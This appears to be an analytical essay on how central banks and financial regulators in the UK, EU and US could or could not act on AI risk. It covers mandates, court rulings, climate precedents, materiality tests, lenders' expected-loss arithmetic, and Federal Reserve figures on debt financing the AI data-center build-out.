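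The Fed has no duty to support wider economic policy, and no official sends it an annual letter about its goals. A Fed governor who wants to help with a national climate or AI policy therefore has to show a connection with employment, prices or the soundness of banks. Only Congress can add another goal, by amending the Federal Reserve Act.

### When a measure leaves the mandate

European judges have had to decide how far a central bank can affect economic policy before it is making that policy. In 2012 the ECB said it was ready to buy the bonds of euro-area governments in difficulty. A group of Germans, including the politician Peter Gauweiler, argued that this was economic policy because it was a program to rescue governments.

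The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed in *Gauweiler* (2015). The judges classified a measure mainly by its objective, and then by the instruments it used. The ECB's stated aim was to make its interest-rate policy work across the euro area, where fears of a breakup had pushed some countries' borrowing costs far above others'. The ECB's statute also allows it to buy bonds in the market, as the program would do. The program might well help hold the euro area together, which is a matter of economic policy, but the Court treated this as an indirect effect.

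A measure with a permitted objective must still be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than necessary. The ECB must also give reasons for the measure. Because these choices are technical and depend on uncertain forecasts, the Court gives the ECB broad discretion and intervenes only for a manifest error.

The claimants in *Weiss* (2018) challenged a much larger program, under which the ECB and national central banks bought some €2 trillion of public-sector bonds to raise inflation. They argued that its effects on government borrowing and commercial banks were so predictable that the ECB must have intended them. The Court answered that a central bank can influence inflation only by affecting the real economy, so forbidding it to use any measure whose side effects it foresaw and accepted would leave it with almost no measures.

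The same reasoning covers effects on a single industry. Suppose the ECB raises its interest rate to bring inflation down, knowing that developers will cancel some data centers. The increase is still monetary policy, because the cancellations help lower inflation by reducing demand for construction workers, equipment and electricity. But if the ECB raised the rate more than it needed to control inflation, so that developers would cancel more data centers, its objective would be to slow AI, and *Weiss* would not protect the decision.

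The German Constitutional Court took a stricter view of the same bond purchases in May 2020. By seven votes to one, its judges called the *Weiss* reasoning on proportionality "not comprehensible" and held that the ECB had exceeded its powers. They objected to the ECB's failure to show how it had weighed the side effects against its monetary aim, not to the side effects themselves, which included effects on savers, house prices and unviable companies that cheap credit kept alive. If the ECB did not supply this reasoning within three months, the German central bank would have to stop taking part in the purchases.

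The ECB discussed proportionality at its June meeting and let the German authorities see internal documents. The German parliament said in July that it was satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission later opened proceedings against Germany over the ruling, since only the EU's own court can strike down an EU act. It dropped them after the German government gave assurances. The ruling still had a lasting effect, as the ECB committed in its 2021 strategy to assessing the proportionality and side effects of its monetary decisions.

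None of these judgments settles how far the ECB can go when it acts mainly to serve its secondary objective. A 2021 lawsuit might have tested this for climate. The environmental group ClientEarth sued the National Bank of Belgium for buying corporate bonds under the ECB's program without regard to the climate. A court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, and ClientEarth dropped its appeal after the ECB changed its purchases.

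### Green bond purchases, and how inflation ended them

Until 2021, both central banks followed market neutrality, buying corporate bonds roughly in proportion to the amounts outstanding. The ECB linked this principle to the treaty's reference to an open market economy. Isabel Schnabel, a member of its executive board, pointed out in 2021 that the same sentence also includes the aim of an efficient allocation of resources. If polluters do not pay for the damage they cause, market prices are already wrong, and a central bank that buys in proportion to the market builds the same error into its purchases.

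In the UK the change began with a letter. In March 2021 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, redefined the government's economic policy to include growth that was environmentally sustainable and consistent with net zero. The Bank of England then held about £20 billion of corporate bonds. In November 2021 it announced that it would stop buying bonds from coal-mining companies and favor the better climate performers within each industry. It wanted to cut the portfolio's carbon intensity by 25 percent by 2025. The usual measure is

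*WACI = Σ wᵢ × (Eᵢ / Rᵢ)*,

where *wᵢ* is company *i*'s share of the portfolio, *Eᵢ* its emissions and *Rᵢ* its revenue.

The Bank bought corporate bonds under the new rules for about three months. In February 2022, with inflation rising, the Monetary Policy Committee voted to stop the purchases and sell the bonds the Bank held. By June 2023 the Bank had sold nearly all of them, so it had no portfolio left by the target date.

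The ECB's experience was similar on a larger scale. In October 2022 it began to tilt its corporate bond purchases, scoring companies on their past emissions, their targets and the quality of their climate reporting. It held about €345 billion of corporate bonds under its main program, but the tilt applied only to the money it reinvested as old bonds matured. It said the tilt would protect its own balance sheet and, under its secondary objective, support EU climate policy. The carbon intensity of its purchases in the last quarter of 2022 was more than 65 percent lower than in the first three quarters. But because inflation was high, it cut reinvestments under the main program from March 2023 and stopped them that July.

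Lowering the carbon intensity of a central bank's purchases does not necessarily lower emissions, since other investors can buy the bonds it avoids. To reduce emissions, the tilts would have had to raise polluters' borrowing costs enough to change what they built. Neither central bank bought bonds under its new rules for long enough to test this well.

Both banks stopped their purchases because they had to shrink their bond holdings to lower inflation, not because they had changed their minds about the climate. The law requires the secondary goal to give way when it conflicts with controlling inflation. A central bank that penalized AI companies through its bond purchases would likewise lose that tool when inflation required it to shrink its holdings, however dangerous AI was at the time.

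### The collateral rules that remain

The climate measures still in force apply to loans that central banks make to commercial banks. A bank that borrows from the ECB pledges assets as collateral, and the ECB lends less than they are worth in case it has to sell them at a loss. This reduction is called a haircut. Since June 15, 2026, the ECB has also applied a climate factor to bonds of companies outside the financial sector. In simplified form, the bank can borrow up to

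*V × (1 − h) × (1 − c)*,

where *V* is the asset's value, *h* the ordinary haircut and *c* the climate factor. GRC Report's *ECB Expands Climate Risk Framework to Corporate Credit Claims* gives the maximum additional reduction as 5 percent. With an ordinary haircut of 10 percent, chosen here for illustration, a bond worth €100 million would support a loan of €90 million without the climate factor and at least €85.5 million with it.

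According to the pensions magazine IPE, the ECB calculates the factor from the industry's results in a climate stress test, the issuer's climate score and the time left until the bond matures. These bonds make up less than 2 percent of the collateral that banks pledge, according to Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026). Even if they all received the maximum reduction, banks' total collateral would lose less than 0.1 percent of its value. The ECB expected a limited immediate effect on banks, according to ESG Today's *ECB Expands Application of Climate Risk Factors in Collateral Framework to Corporate Loans*.

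In July 2026 the ECB decided to extend the factor to certain bank loans to companies, from the end of 2027 at the earliest. The ECB (2026) justifies the extension on financial grounds, as protection against a fall in the value of collateral during the transition to a low-carbon economy. Broeders and Gybas (2026), in *Climate factors*, an article on the ECB's blog, also start from potential financial losses. A judge applying *Gauweiler* could therefore treat any disadvantage to polluters as a side effect.

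The Bank of England has done the same. In 2024 it stopped accepting mortgages on homes below minimum energy-efficiency standards, and adjusted its haircuts for energy labels and for flood and subsidence risk, according to CETEx's *Climate related risks and the future of collateral frameworks*. In June 2026 it announced it would also exclude the bonds of thermal-coal miners. In a letter, Bailey says the mortgage measures cover more than three-quarters of the collateral in the Bank's main lending facilities, and describes them as protection for its balance sheet. He also calls climate policy a matter "for Government", and sees the Bank's role as assessing how the climate and climate policy will affect prices, the financial system and the firms it supervises.

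### What a partial deletion did

The Chancellor's letters can also remove a goal. In November 2023 Jeremy Hunt sent the Financial Policy Committee a new remit with a shorter list of government priorities for the financial industry: growth and competitiveness, competition and innovation, home ownership, and investment in productive businesses. He dropped climate change and energy security, which had been a priority before. But in HM Treasury's *Financial Policy Committee Remit and Recommendations* (2023), Hunt still told the committee to treat climate risks as relevant to financial stability, and net zero remained part of the government's economic strategy.

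The Bank's legal duties had therefore changed very little, but it still cut its climate work. Claeys, Poensgen and colleagues, writing at the London School of Economics, report that Bailey told a Lords committee the Bank had moved resources from climate to operational and cyber risks after the letter. The campaign group Positive Money wrote to him that the letter did not justify this, since climate remained part of the stability mandate. That seems legally correct, but a central bank has limited staff and many risks to study, and the Chancellor had indicated which ones the government cared about less.

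Labour and the Conservatives disagreed about whether to reverse the change. A Lords committee had warned that adding subjects such as climate could make it harder for the Bank to put its primary objectives first. In Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), Lord Livermore rejected that warning on behalf of Labour, then in opposition. The Conservative minister replied that expanding the letters again would be unhelpful.

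Labour took office two months later. In November 2024 the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, asked the committee to consider how climate risks could affect financial stability over the near and long term, a request that a Treasury minister, Rigby (2025), later quoted to Parliament in *Carbon Emissions*. A year later, Reeves called the climate and nature crisis "the greatest long-term global challenge that we face". But Bailey wrote in June 2026 that other risks had moved up the agenda and that the Bank must balance its resources among them.

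In the United States, bank regulators took up climate risk and then retreated from it without any change in their legal goals. In December 2020 the Fed joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that work together on climate risk. In 2023 it ran a trial climate exercise with six large banks, which had no consequences for their capital. That October it and the other federal bank regulators issued principles for how banks with more than $100 billion in assets should manage climate risk. The Fed left the network on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, saying that the group's work now covered issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". The regulators withdrew the principles in October 2025.

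The Fed said its climate work was only a study of financial risk, but the work still ended. A financial reason makes a measure easier to defend in court, but later officials can still drop the measure.

### What British and EU policy now asks for on AI

Hunt's 2023 letter to the Financial Policy Committee mentioned distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, but not AI. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), Reeves asked the committee to consider risks to financial stability from the widespread adoption of AI, and to support the government's plan for the financial industry, which included the "safe adoption" of AI.

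John Healey, who became Chancellor in 2026, went further in his letter of October 28 that year. According to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), he asked the committee to consider risks from frontier models and AI agents, as well as the financing of AI investment and its interaction with credit markets. These subjects are close to the ones that worry AI safety advocates, but Healey wants the committee to understand AI's risks in order to foster adoption and protect trust in the financial sector. He also wants bank capital rules to "support, rather than unduly constrain, investment in the UK economy". His definition of the government's economic policy centers on growth and does not mention AI.

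The Bank's next steps fit those instructions. On November 26 it warned about heavy and opaque borrowing for data centers and about risks from frontier models. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank also set out plans that day to lower capital requirements for British lenders with mainly domestic business. Bailey took a position on AI safety by calling for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing AI models before and after release, but testing a model does not restrict the money available to build it.

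EU policy also combines safety with promotion. The purpose of the 2024 AI Act, set out in Article 1, is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan to at least triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years, and it is trying to mobilize €200 billion for AI investment. If the ECB looked to these policies for guidance under Article 127(1), it would find more reason to lower the cost of financing data centers than to raise it.

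### A sentence on AI safety in a remit letter

A future Chancellor might add this to the definition of economic policy: "The government seeks to reduce the risk of severe harm from frontier AI, including by slowing its development." Two committees would receive this sentence, but neither could do much to act on it.

The Monetary Policy Committee could not set interest rates higher than its inflation target required. If two paths for interest rates were equally good for inflation, it could choose the one that discouraged AI investment more, but either path would affect every other borrower too. The Bank has no corporate bonds left, so it could not shift its holdings away from AI companies. It could apply a larger haircut to AI companies' bonds when banks pledge them as collateral, but the ECB's climate factor suggests the effect might be small.

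The Financial Policy Committee has more suitable tools, because it can direct regulators to raise certain capital requirements and recommend other changes. If two rules protected the financial system equally well, it could choose the one that would lead banks to lend less for frontier AI. It could not adopt a rule that made the system less stable, and Section 9C would stop it from restricting lending so severely that, in its opinion, the financial sector could contribute much less to growth. A letter from the Chancellor could not override that limit, because it is set by an Act of Parliament. Members who believed the government's forecasts of AI-driven growth might conclude that any effective restriction was unlawful.

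The sentence's placement would also matter. If the Chancellor listed severe harm from AI among the matters relevant to financial stability, but left it out of the definition of economic policy, the committee would study how an AI disaster might damage banks and markets, much as it already does for climate. It could ask banks to prepare for such a disaster, but it would have no instruction to make one less likely.

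A committee that wanted to act could use Schnabel's argument about efficiency. If AI laboratories do not pay for the risks they impose on everyone else, lenders are charging them too little. However, catastrophic AI risk has no accepted equivalent of emissions per unit of revenue, which climate officials can use to rank companies. Computing power is easy to count, but a cautious laboratory and a reckless one might use the same amount.

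Other routes would give an AI safety goal more force, and more people would have to agree to each of them.

| Route | Who adopts it | What it could do | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK remit letter | The Chancellor | Guide choices that leave the primary goal and section 9C intact | The next Chancellor, by letter |
| UK statute | Parliament | Create a new objective, or a matter to consider, and change section 9C | Parliament, by a new Act |
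| EU economic policy | Usually the Commission, the European Parliament and national governments | Give the ECB a policy to support, in ways it chooses itself | The same bodies; the ECB could also give it less weight |
| EU treaty | All member states | Change the ECB's objectives or their order | All member states |
| Federal Reserve Act | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Give the Fed any lawful goal that Congress defines | Congress, in the same way |

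A remit letter would still be more legitimate than a goal central bankers set themselves, because the Chancellor is an elected politician and the Treasury publishes the letter and sends copies to parliamentary committees. But critics who follow Tucker would ask why an independent committee should decide how much growth to give up for safety when the minister who wrote the letter could propose a law on AI.

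The greater weakness is that the sentence could soon disappear. Sunak, Hunt, Reeves and Healey have all been Chancellor since 2021, and the last change came without a general election. The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026) describes Healey's October Budget as the first under Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. A developer planning a data center that will operate for decades could reasonably expect to outlast the Chancellor who wanted to stop it. Work on a goal can also shrink even if a new Chancellor keeps some mention of it, as the Bank's climate staff found.

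A statute is harder to undo. Parliament told the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority to have regard to the net-zero target in June 2023, and Hunt's letter five months later could not change that. But supporters of a similar law on AI would have to win a vote in Parliament, and with those votes they could limit the training of dangerous models directly.

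## When harm to the world counts as financial risk

If a legislature has not made AI safety a goal, a financial regulator can still act on AI's dangers as far as they threaten banks or investors. How far that is depends on whose losses count. Materiality is the legal and accounting test of whether a fact matters enough to report. Under single materiality, a company counts only what affects its own finances, and through them its investors and lenders. Under double materiality, it also counts what it does to people and the environment, even if this never costs it anything. If an AI model helped terrorists make a pathogen, the deaths would count under double materiality, but under single materiality they would count only if the developer, its investors or its lenders stood to lose money.

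### Whose losses the law counts

The American test comes from a takeover dispute. In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34 percent of TSC Industries, proposed to acquire all of TSC's assets. A TSC shareholder complained that the two companies had asked for shareholders' votes without fully disclosing how much influence National already had or how good the terms were. An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, meaning that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

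Twelve years later, in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when an uncertain event is material. Basic had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then announced one, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude, so even an unlikely event can be material if it is large enough. An unlikely but enormous AI disaster could therefore be material, but it would count for what it would do to the company, because the Court measured magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity".

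The international standards apply the same test. The ISSB, which writes sustainability reporting standards for use around the world, asks companies to report sustainability risks that could affect their cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. Its parent body, the IFRS Foundation, says the reports are meant for investors, lenders and other creditors deciding whether to provide money. A company that poisons a river doesn't have to report it under these standards if the damage will never cost the company money.

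EU law uses double materiality. Under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the EU's sustainability reporting standards, an impact can be material purely because of what it does to people or the environment, though it may later affect the company's finances too. Companies report for trade unions and civil society as well as for investors. They must add their own information about material impacts that the standard's listed topics do not cover, so those topics need not mention AI catastrophe.

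Lawmakers have since reduced how many companies must report. In 2025 they postponed the deadlines for companies that had not yet started reporting. That July the Commission also let companies already reporting omit the expected financial effects of certain sustainability risks for 2025 and 2026, according to the International Nut and Dried Fruit Council. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) then limited the duty to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees. The earlier thresholds for large companies were any two of €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees, according to the law firm Eubelius.

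The Commission also removed more than 60 percent of the standards' mandatory data points (European Commission, *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards*, 2026). The revised standards keep double materiality. They entered into force on November 10, 2026, and apply to financial years from January 2027 (XBRL International, *Revised ESRS become law*).

The cuts matter for AI because the directive's preamble treats the largest companies as the most consequential for society and the environment, but headcount is a poor guide to what an AI laboratory can do. A laboratory with 900 employees could train a dangerous model without having to report. One above the threshold could withhold technical details that qualify as trade secrets. Certain groups based outside the EU fall under a separate standard, and their first reports are not expected until 2029, according to Mondaq's *Revised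 ESRS And Voluntary Sustainability Reporting Standards Become Final* (2026). The standards also don't require companies to change what they do, so a laboratory could accurately report a severe danger and go on training.

These reporting rules also do not give bank supervisors a wider mandate. The EU's capital rules for banks define environmental, social and governance risk as the risk of a negative financial impact on the bank. European supervisors therefore apply single materiality when they decide how much capital a loan needs, much as American supervisors do under safety and soundness.

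### What a lender's expected loss leaves out

A bank's expected loss on a loan is

*EL = PD × LGD × L*,

where *PD* is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, *LGD* (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank then fails to recover, and *L* is the amount lent. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a profitable AI developer. The probability of default is 1 percent and the bank would lose 40 percent in a default, so the expected loss is

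*0.01 × 0.40 × $1 billion = $4 million*.

Now suppose the bank learns that the model it is funding has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage to people who have no dealings with the developer. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. The expected loss on the loan is still $4 million, because none of the three quantities has changed. That loss would rise only if the damage made the developer more likely to default or left the bank with less to recover.

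Even then, the bank can't lose more than the $1 billion it lent. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year can therefore add at most $1 million a year to the bank's expected loss on this loan. The limit is the same whether the disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion, provided that either would bankrupt the developer. The bank's calculation therefore leaves out the harm beyond what it could lose on the loan, which is very close to what AI safety advocates care about most.

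Caution can even make a developer look like a worse borrower. A laboratory that delays a release for six months of safety tests gives up revenue and may become more likely to default. A rival that skips the tests and wins the customers looks safer to a lender until something goes wrong.

Supervisors require banks to hold capital to absorb unusually large losses. The international formula for banks that use their own risk models is designed to cover losses in all but about one year in a thousand. It is not meant to help a bank survive a much rarer catastrophe, so a supervisor who wanted to raise capital requirements to account for one would need a different argument.

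### How the harm could return to the lender

Liability is the most direct way for harm to the world to become a lender's financial risk. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of an accident so costly that lawsuits bankrupt the developer. The default probability then rises to about 1.5 percent and the expected loss to about $6 million. An accident of this size is plausible, but courts can take years to assign blame, and a lender with a three-year loan may be repaid before the verdict.

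Lenders may also lose little if the borrower goes bankrupt. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in liability for wildfires linked to its equipment. Its bondholders recovered most or all of what it owed them, while a trust for the fire victims could not pay their claims in full. Likewise, a bank with a claim on an AI developer's chips would be paid before the victims when the chips were sold. A supervisor could defend a small increase in the default probability by pointing to past industrial accidents or to what insurers charge for similar risks, but the figure for a particular model would be little more than a guess.

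Sudden regulation could hurt lenders faster, well within the term of a loan. After a serious incident, governments might halt large training runs, leaving a developer with debt payments to make and much less to sell. In March 2011, days after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, and they never restarted. Similarly, a careful AI developer could fail because of an incident at a reckless competitor, and many loans might go bad at the same time.

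This is probably the route on which a supervisor can do the most useful analysis, because the effect of a halt on a data center's income is an ordinary cash-flow question. The probability of a halt is much harder to estimate. If the supervisor puts it at 2 percent a year, assumes that half of all affected developers would default, and expects banks to lose 60 percent on those defaults because few buyers would want the chips, the expected loss on the loan rises by $6 million. At 0.2 percent, it rises by $600,000. There is no record of past halts to show which figure is closer. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since the supervisor would be restricting loans to AI because politicians might one day restrict AI.

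Cyberattacks on banks are the most immediate danger. An attacker could use a model to find weaknesses in a bank's systems, steal money or stop payments for days. Supervisors have clear authority to deal with such attacks, and the Bank of England's warnings about frontier models include them. Supervisors have some data on losses from past attacks, but not on what much more capable models would make possible. But refusing the $1 billion loan to the developer wouldn't make a bank's own systems any less exposed. A capital charge on AI loans would therefore be poorly targeted, and the natural response is to require better defenses and backup systems.

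The last route is damage to the whole economy. A pension fund that owns a small piece of nearly every large company cannot avoid such damage by selling one of them. A fund with $100 billion in assets might hold $100 million in shares of an AI developer. If the developer takes more risks and its shares rise by 20 percent, the fund gains $20 million. If the same risks reduce the expected value of the fund's other holdings by 0.1 percent, it loses about $100 million. Madison Condon, a law professor, argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that diversified investors therefore have a financial reason to oppose harm by the companies they own.

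Condon's argument makes sense for the pension fund, but it fits the legal tests less well. The *Basic* test concerns the company whose shares are for sale, and a fund's loss on its other shares is not part of that company's activity. For a bank supervisor, this route is relevant only if the damage leads to defaults. Of the four routes, this one also has the most uncertain probability and timing. A supervisor could describe such a disaster in a scenario and ask what banks would lose, but could not credibly say whether its yearly probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

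### Whether lenders create the risk they later bear

Supporters of a broader view reply that examining loans one at a time overlooks a danger that lenders help create as a group and would suffer from together. Suppose there are 100 equal banks, and each $1 billion loan to an AI developer raises the yearly probability of an economy-wide disaster that would cost the banks $1 trillion in total by 1 in 100,000. Each loan then costs the banking system an expected $10 million a year, of which the bank that made it bears only $100,000. If the loan earns $5 million in profit, the bank will make it, even though the banks as a group would be better off if none of them made such loans.

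Macroprudential policy exists to deal with problems with this structure. In a housing boom, each bank's mortgages help push up prices, and all the banks lose when prices fall. The argument about AI also formally stays within single materiality, because it counts only the banks' $1 trillion loss and ignores all other harm from the disaster.

Critics object that this argument brings in double materiality indirectly. Nearly any great harm would eventually damage banks, so a supervisor who may act on any harm that could reach them has, in effect, a mandate to prevent harm in general. Fuest and his colleagues made the same objection about wars and trade conflicts. The critics' case is also stronger for AI than for housing, because the danger in housing comes from debt and asset prices, which financial regulators understand and are supposed to watch. The danger from AI would come from what a model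 does, which they have no particular ability to judge.

An ordinary capital requirement protects a bank even if the borrower gets its money elsewhere, because the bank then holds more capital or fewer risky loans. A requirement meant to prevent an AI disaster protects the bank only if it slows or changes AI development, so it fails if a private credit fund makes the loan instead and the developer trains the same model. A supervisor who relied on the collective argument would therefore have to defend a view about AI policy, including whether slower development at home would make a disaster less likely. That goes well beyond judging loans, though it does not prove bad faith.

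If a liability claim would bankrupt a borrower, the claim is a credit risk, whatever the supervisor's other motives. The objection therefore does not show that a supervisor must ignore a loss just because it begins with harm to outsiders. The dispute is about how long and uncertain the chain from harm to financial loss can be before the financial risk no longer justifies the supervisor's action.

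### What the climate debate settled and left open

Regulators have already had this argument about climate change. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said at Lloyd's of London in 2015 that climate change could affect the financial system through physical damage, liability claims and a sudden shift to a cleaner economy. Few people now deny that a flood or a carbon tax can make a loan go bad, or that a supervisor may take this into account. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, accepted in a 2023 speech that climate change was real, but did not believe that it posed a serious risk to large banks or to US financial stability. He wanted supervisors to treat it like any other source of loss.

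Evidence on past disasters gives him some support. In a 2021 paper, Kristian Blickle, Sarah Hamerling and Donald Morgan of the New York Fed found that weather disasters over the previous quarter century had small or insignificant effects on American banks, partly because people borrow to rebuild and the new loans offset losses on old ones. But past losses may not predict losses in a warmer world, and the study covers physical damage rather than sudden changes in policy.

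Whether regulators should act on harm that is still far off remains disputed. Carney noted that financial stability policy looks ahead about a decade, while the worst climate damage will come later. He warned that by the time climate change was clearly a financial stability problem, it might be too late to prevent the damage. The economist John Cochrane drew the opposite conclusion in a 2021 essay, *The Fallacy of Climate Financial Risk*. He argued that if the danger lies beyond the period regulators can sensibly assess, calling it financial risk is a way of making climate policy without asking voters.

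Researchers also disagree about what to do when nobody can measure the risk. Hugues Chenet, Josh Ryan-Collins and Frank van Lerven argued in 2021 that climate risk was too uncertain for supervisors to wait for reliable probabilities, and recommended a precautionary approach. That approach would suit AI even better. But supervisors cannot use precaution to decide how far to raise a requirement, and relying on it weakens their claim that the measure rests on an assessment of credit risk. The ECB took a safer course by basing its climate factor partly on a stress test and keeping it small.

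Even estimates of economic damage from climate change can turn out to be wrong. In 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System based the economic damage in its scenarios on a *Nature* paper by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues. They retracted it in December 2025, after critics found problems in its data and methods.

### Less data and a shorter horizon

A supervisor studying AI would have much less evidence. Climate researchers have measurements of each company's emissions, long weather records and insurance claims from thousands of disasters. Blickle and his colleagues could not have written a similar paper about AI catastrophes, because none has happened. A supervisor may find forecasters' probabilities informative, but a bank that disputed its capital requirement would ask why the supervisor had chosen one forecaster over another.

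A single borrower's contribution to the harm is also harder to establish with AI than with carbon emissions. An additional ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whichever company emits it, but one AI model could cause a disaster while a hundred others of similar size caused none. A lender would have to know which laboratory was dangerous, and that depends more on the laboratory's security and testing than on how much computing power it bought.

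On timing, however, AI may fit a financial mandate better than climate does. If the dangers that AI safety advocates describe arrive within five years, loans made today will still be outstanding. Cochrane's complaint about distant risks would then be much weaker. A supervisor could reasonably ask about AI accidents and government responses over the same period it uses for any other threat to a borrower's income.

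A short horizon doesn't help with the most extreme cases. If an AI system destroyed most of the economy, no realistic amount of capital would keep banks solvent, and their solvency would hardly matter. Financial rules are better suited to an accident that bankrupts one developer, or a cyberattack that closes several banks for a week, than to the disasters that AI safety advocates most want to prevent.

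A supervisor who accepted this could still ask banks what they would lose if governments halted large training runs for a year. Banks could answer without forecasting a catastrophe, and their answers might justify requiring more capital against loans to AI developers. But the losses, and therefore the capital required, would be the same whether the halt prevented a disaster or proved unnecessary.

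## Evidence that the AI build-out threatens financial and price stability

No AI disaster has yet bankrupted a lender, but companies have already borrowed to build data centers, and central banks can measure much of that debt without deciding whether AI is dangerous. They worry that investors may have paid for more computing capacity than customers will want, and that the resulting losses could spread through the financial system. They also worry that the construction may be pushing up prices now, whether or not it turns out to be profitable.

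### What the Federal Reserve counted

The November 13, 2026 edition of the Fed's twice-yearly review of financial stability was the first with a section on how companies finance data centers, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Debt issued for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Among nonfinancial companies, it rose from less than 6 percent of new investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

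| Measure | Fed's figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New computing-related debt in 2026, to October | Over $680 billion | Borrowing mostly by investment-grade technology companies |
| Outstanding public debt for computing | Over $1.1 trillion | Leaves out private credit |
| Debt of seven large technology companies | About $800 billion | Only what is on their balance sheets |
| The same companies' leases that have not begun | Over $1 trillion | Future rent, undiscounted |
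| The same companies' guarantees and contract commitments | Over $2 trillion | Maximum amounts, undiscounted |
| Exposure of the largest US bank holding companies | Close to $1 trillion | Also includes private credit vehicles and utilities |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The amounts in the table overlap, so adding them would count some debt more than once. For example, a bond Oracle sold in 2026 to pay for a data center could appear in each of the first three rows, and in the last if a bank holds it. News reports also disagree on some details. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the seven companies' debt above $800 billion by the middle of the year, while Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected it to pass that level before the end of the year.

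The banks' losses could be much smaller than their exposure. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and banks recovered 60 percent of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $40 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after nearly $550 billion of hypothetical losses. The Fed describes the banking system as sound and resilient. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that banks' capital is near record levels, though they still have large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets.

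In September and October, the New York Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, broker-dealers, investment funds and advisory firms what might shock the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87 percent) named AI, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. The 87 percent figure drew the most attention, though the survey was very small. The contacts know the markets well, but they are not a random sample, and the Fed says their answers do not represent its own views.

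The AI category is also broad. Schroeder reports that respondents were thinking of cyberattacks and complex financing as well as disappointing earnings. Cyberattacks also had their own category, which rose from 4 people in the spring to 10 in the fall. AI was the most common worry, but 樊 reports that respondents thought cyberattacks and government debt would have the most severe consequences. Concern about AI was already rising in the spring. *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May edition, noted more of it than in the previous fall.

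### Promises that do not yet count as debt

Suppose a developer with weak credit wants to build a data center. A large cloud company agrees to rent it for 15 years at $1 billion a year, starting when the building is ready in 2028. The developer uses the lease to get a loan. Until the building is ready, the cloud company discloses the lease in the notes to its accounts but does not record a debt. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) compares this to the way many Irish apartment developments raise money.

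The Fed's figure for leases would include the full $15 billion, but money due years from now costs less than money due today. The value of a yearly payment *P* over *n* years at an interest rate *r* is

*PV = P × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r*.

Discounted at 6 percent, the 15 payments are worth about $9.7 billion when the lease begins. Accountants record leases on the balance sheet at discounted values like this, which is one reason the Fed calls the two sets of figures "not directly comparable". The cloud company also gets the use of a building for its rent, and the lease will be worthwhile if the company has enough customers.

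The $2 trillion row includes two other kinds of promise. Under a take-or-pay contract, a company pays for electricity or computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. Under a residual value guarantee, a chipmaker promises a lender that the chips securing a loan will still be worth a certain amount. If the guaranteed value is *G* and the chips sell for *V*, the chipmaker owes

*max(0, G − V)*.

If a company guaranteed that the chips would sell for $600 million and they sold for $200 million, it would owe $400 million. If they sold for $700 million, it would owe nothing, but a total of maximum amounts would still include the full $600 million. The total of more than $3 trillion is therefore an upper limit on what the companies may have to pay, and their losses could be much smaller.

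Many of these promises could come due at the same time. When demand for computing falls, used chips lose value and chipmakers sell fewer new ones, so Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees while its own profits were shrinking. The Fed notes that the largest companies may absorb losses that would otherwise fall on the rest of the financial system, but that a downturn could therefore cost them far more than their balance sheets show.

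If the large companies did not absorb the losses, much of the damage would fall outside the banks. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of this debt. Share prices of business development companies had recently fallen, and funds of this type were limiting investors' withdrawals, so some of these lenders were under strain before any collapse in AI.

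### Money that returns to the investor

Large companies also support smaller ones by buying shares in them. When the smaller company spends that money on the investor's own products, analysts call it circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit, and holds a stake it values at $10 billion. But no outside customer has paid yet, and the chipmaker has $4 billion less cash than before.

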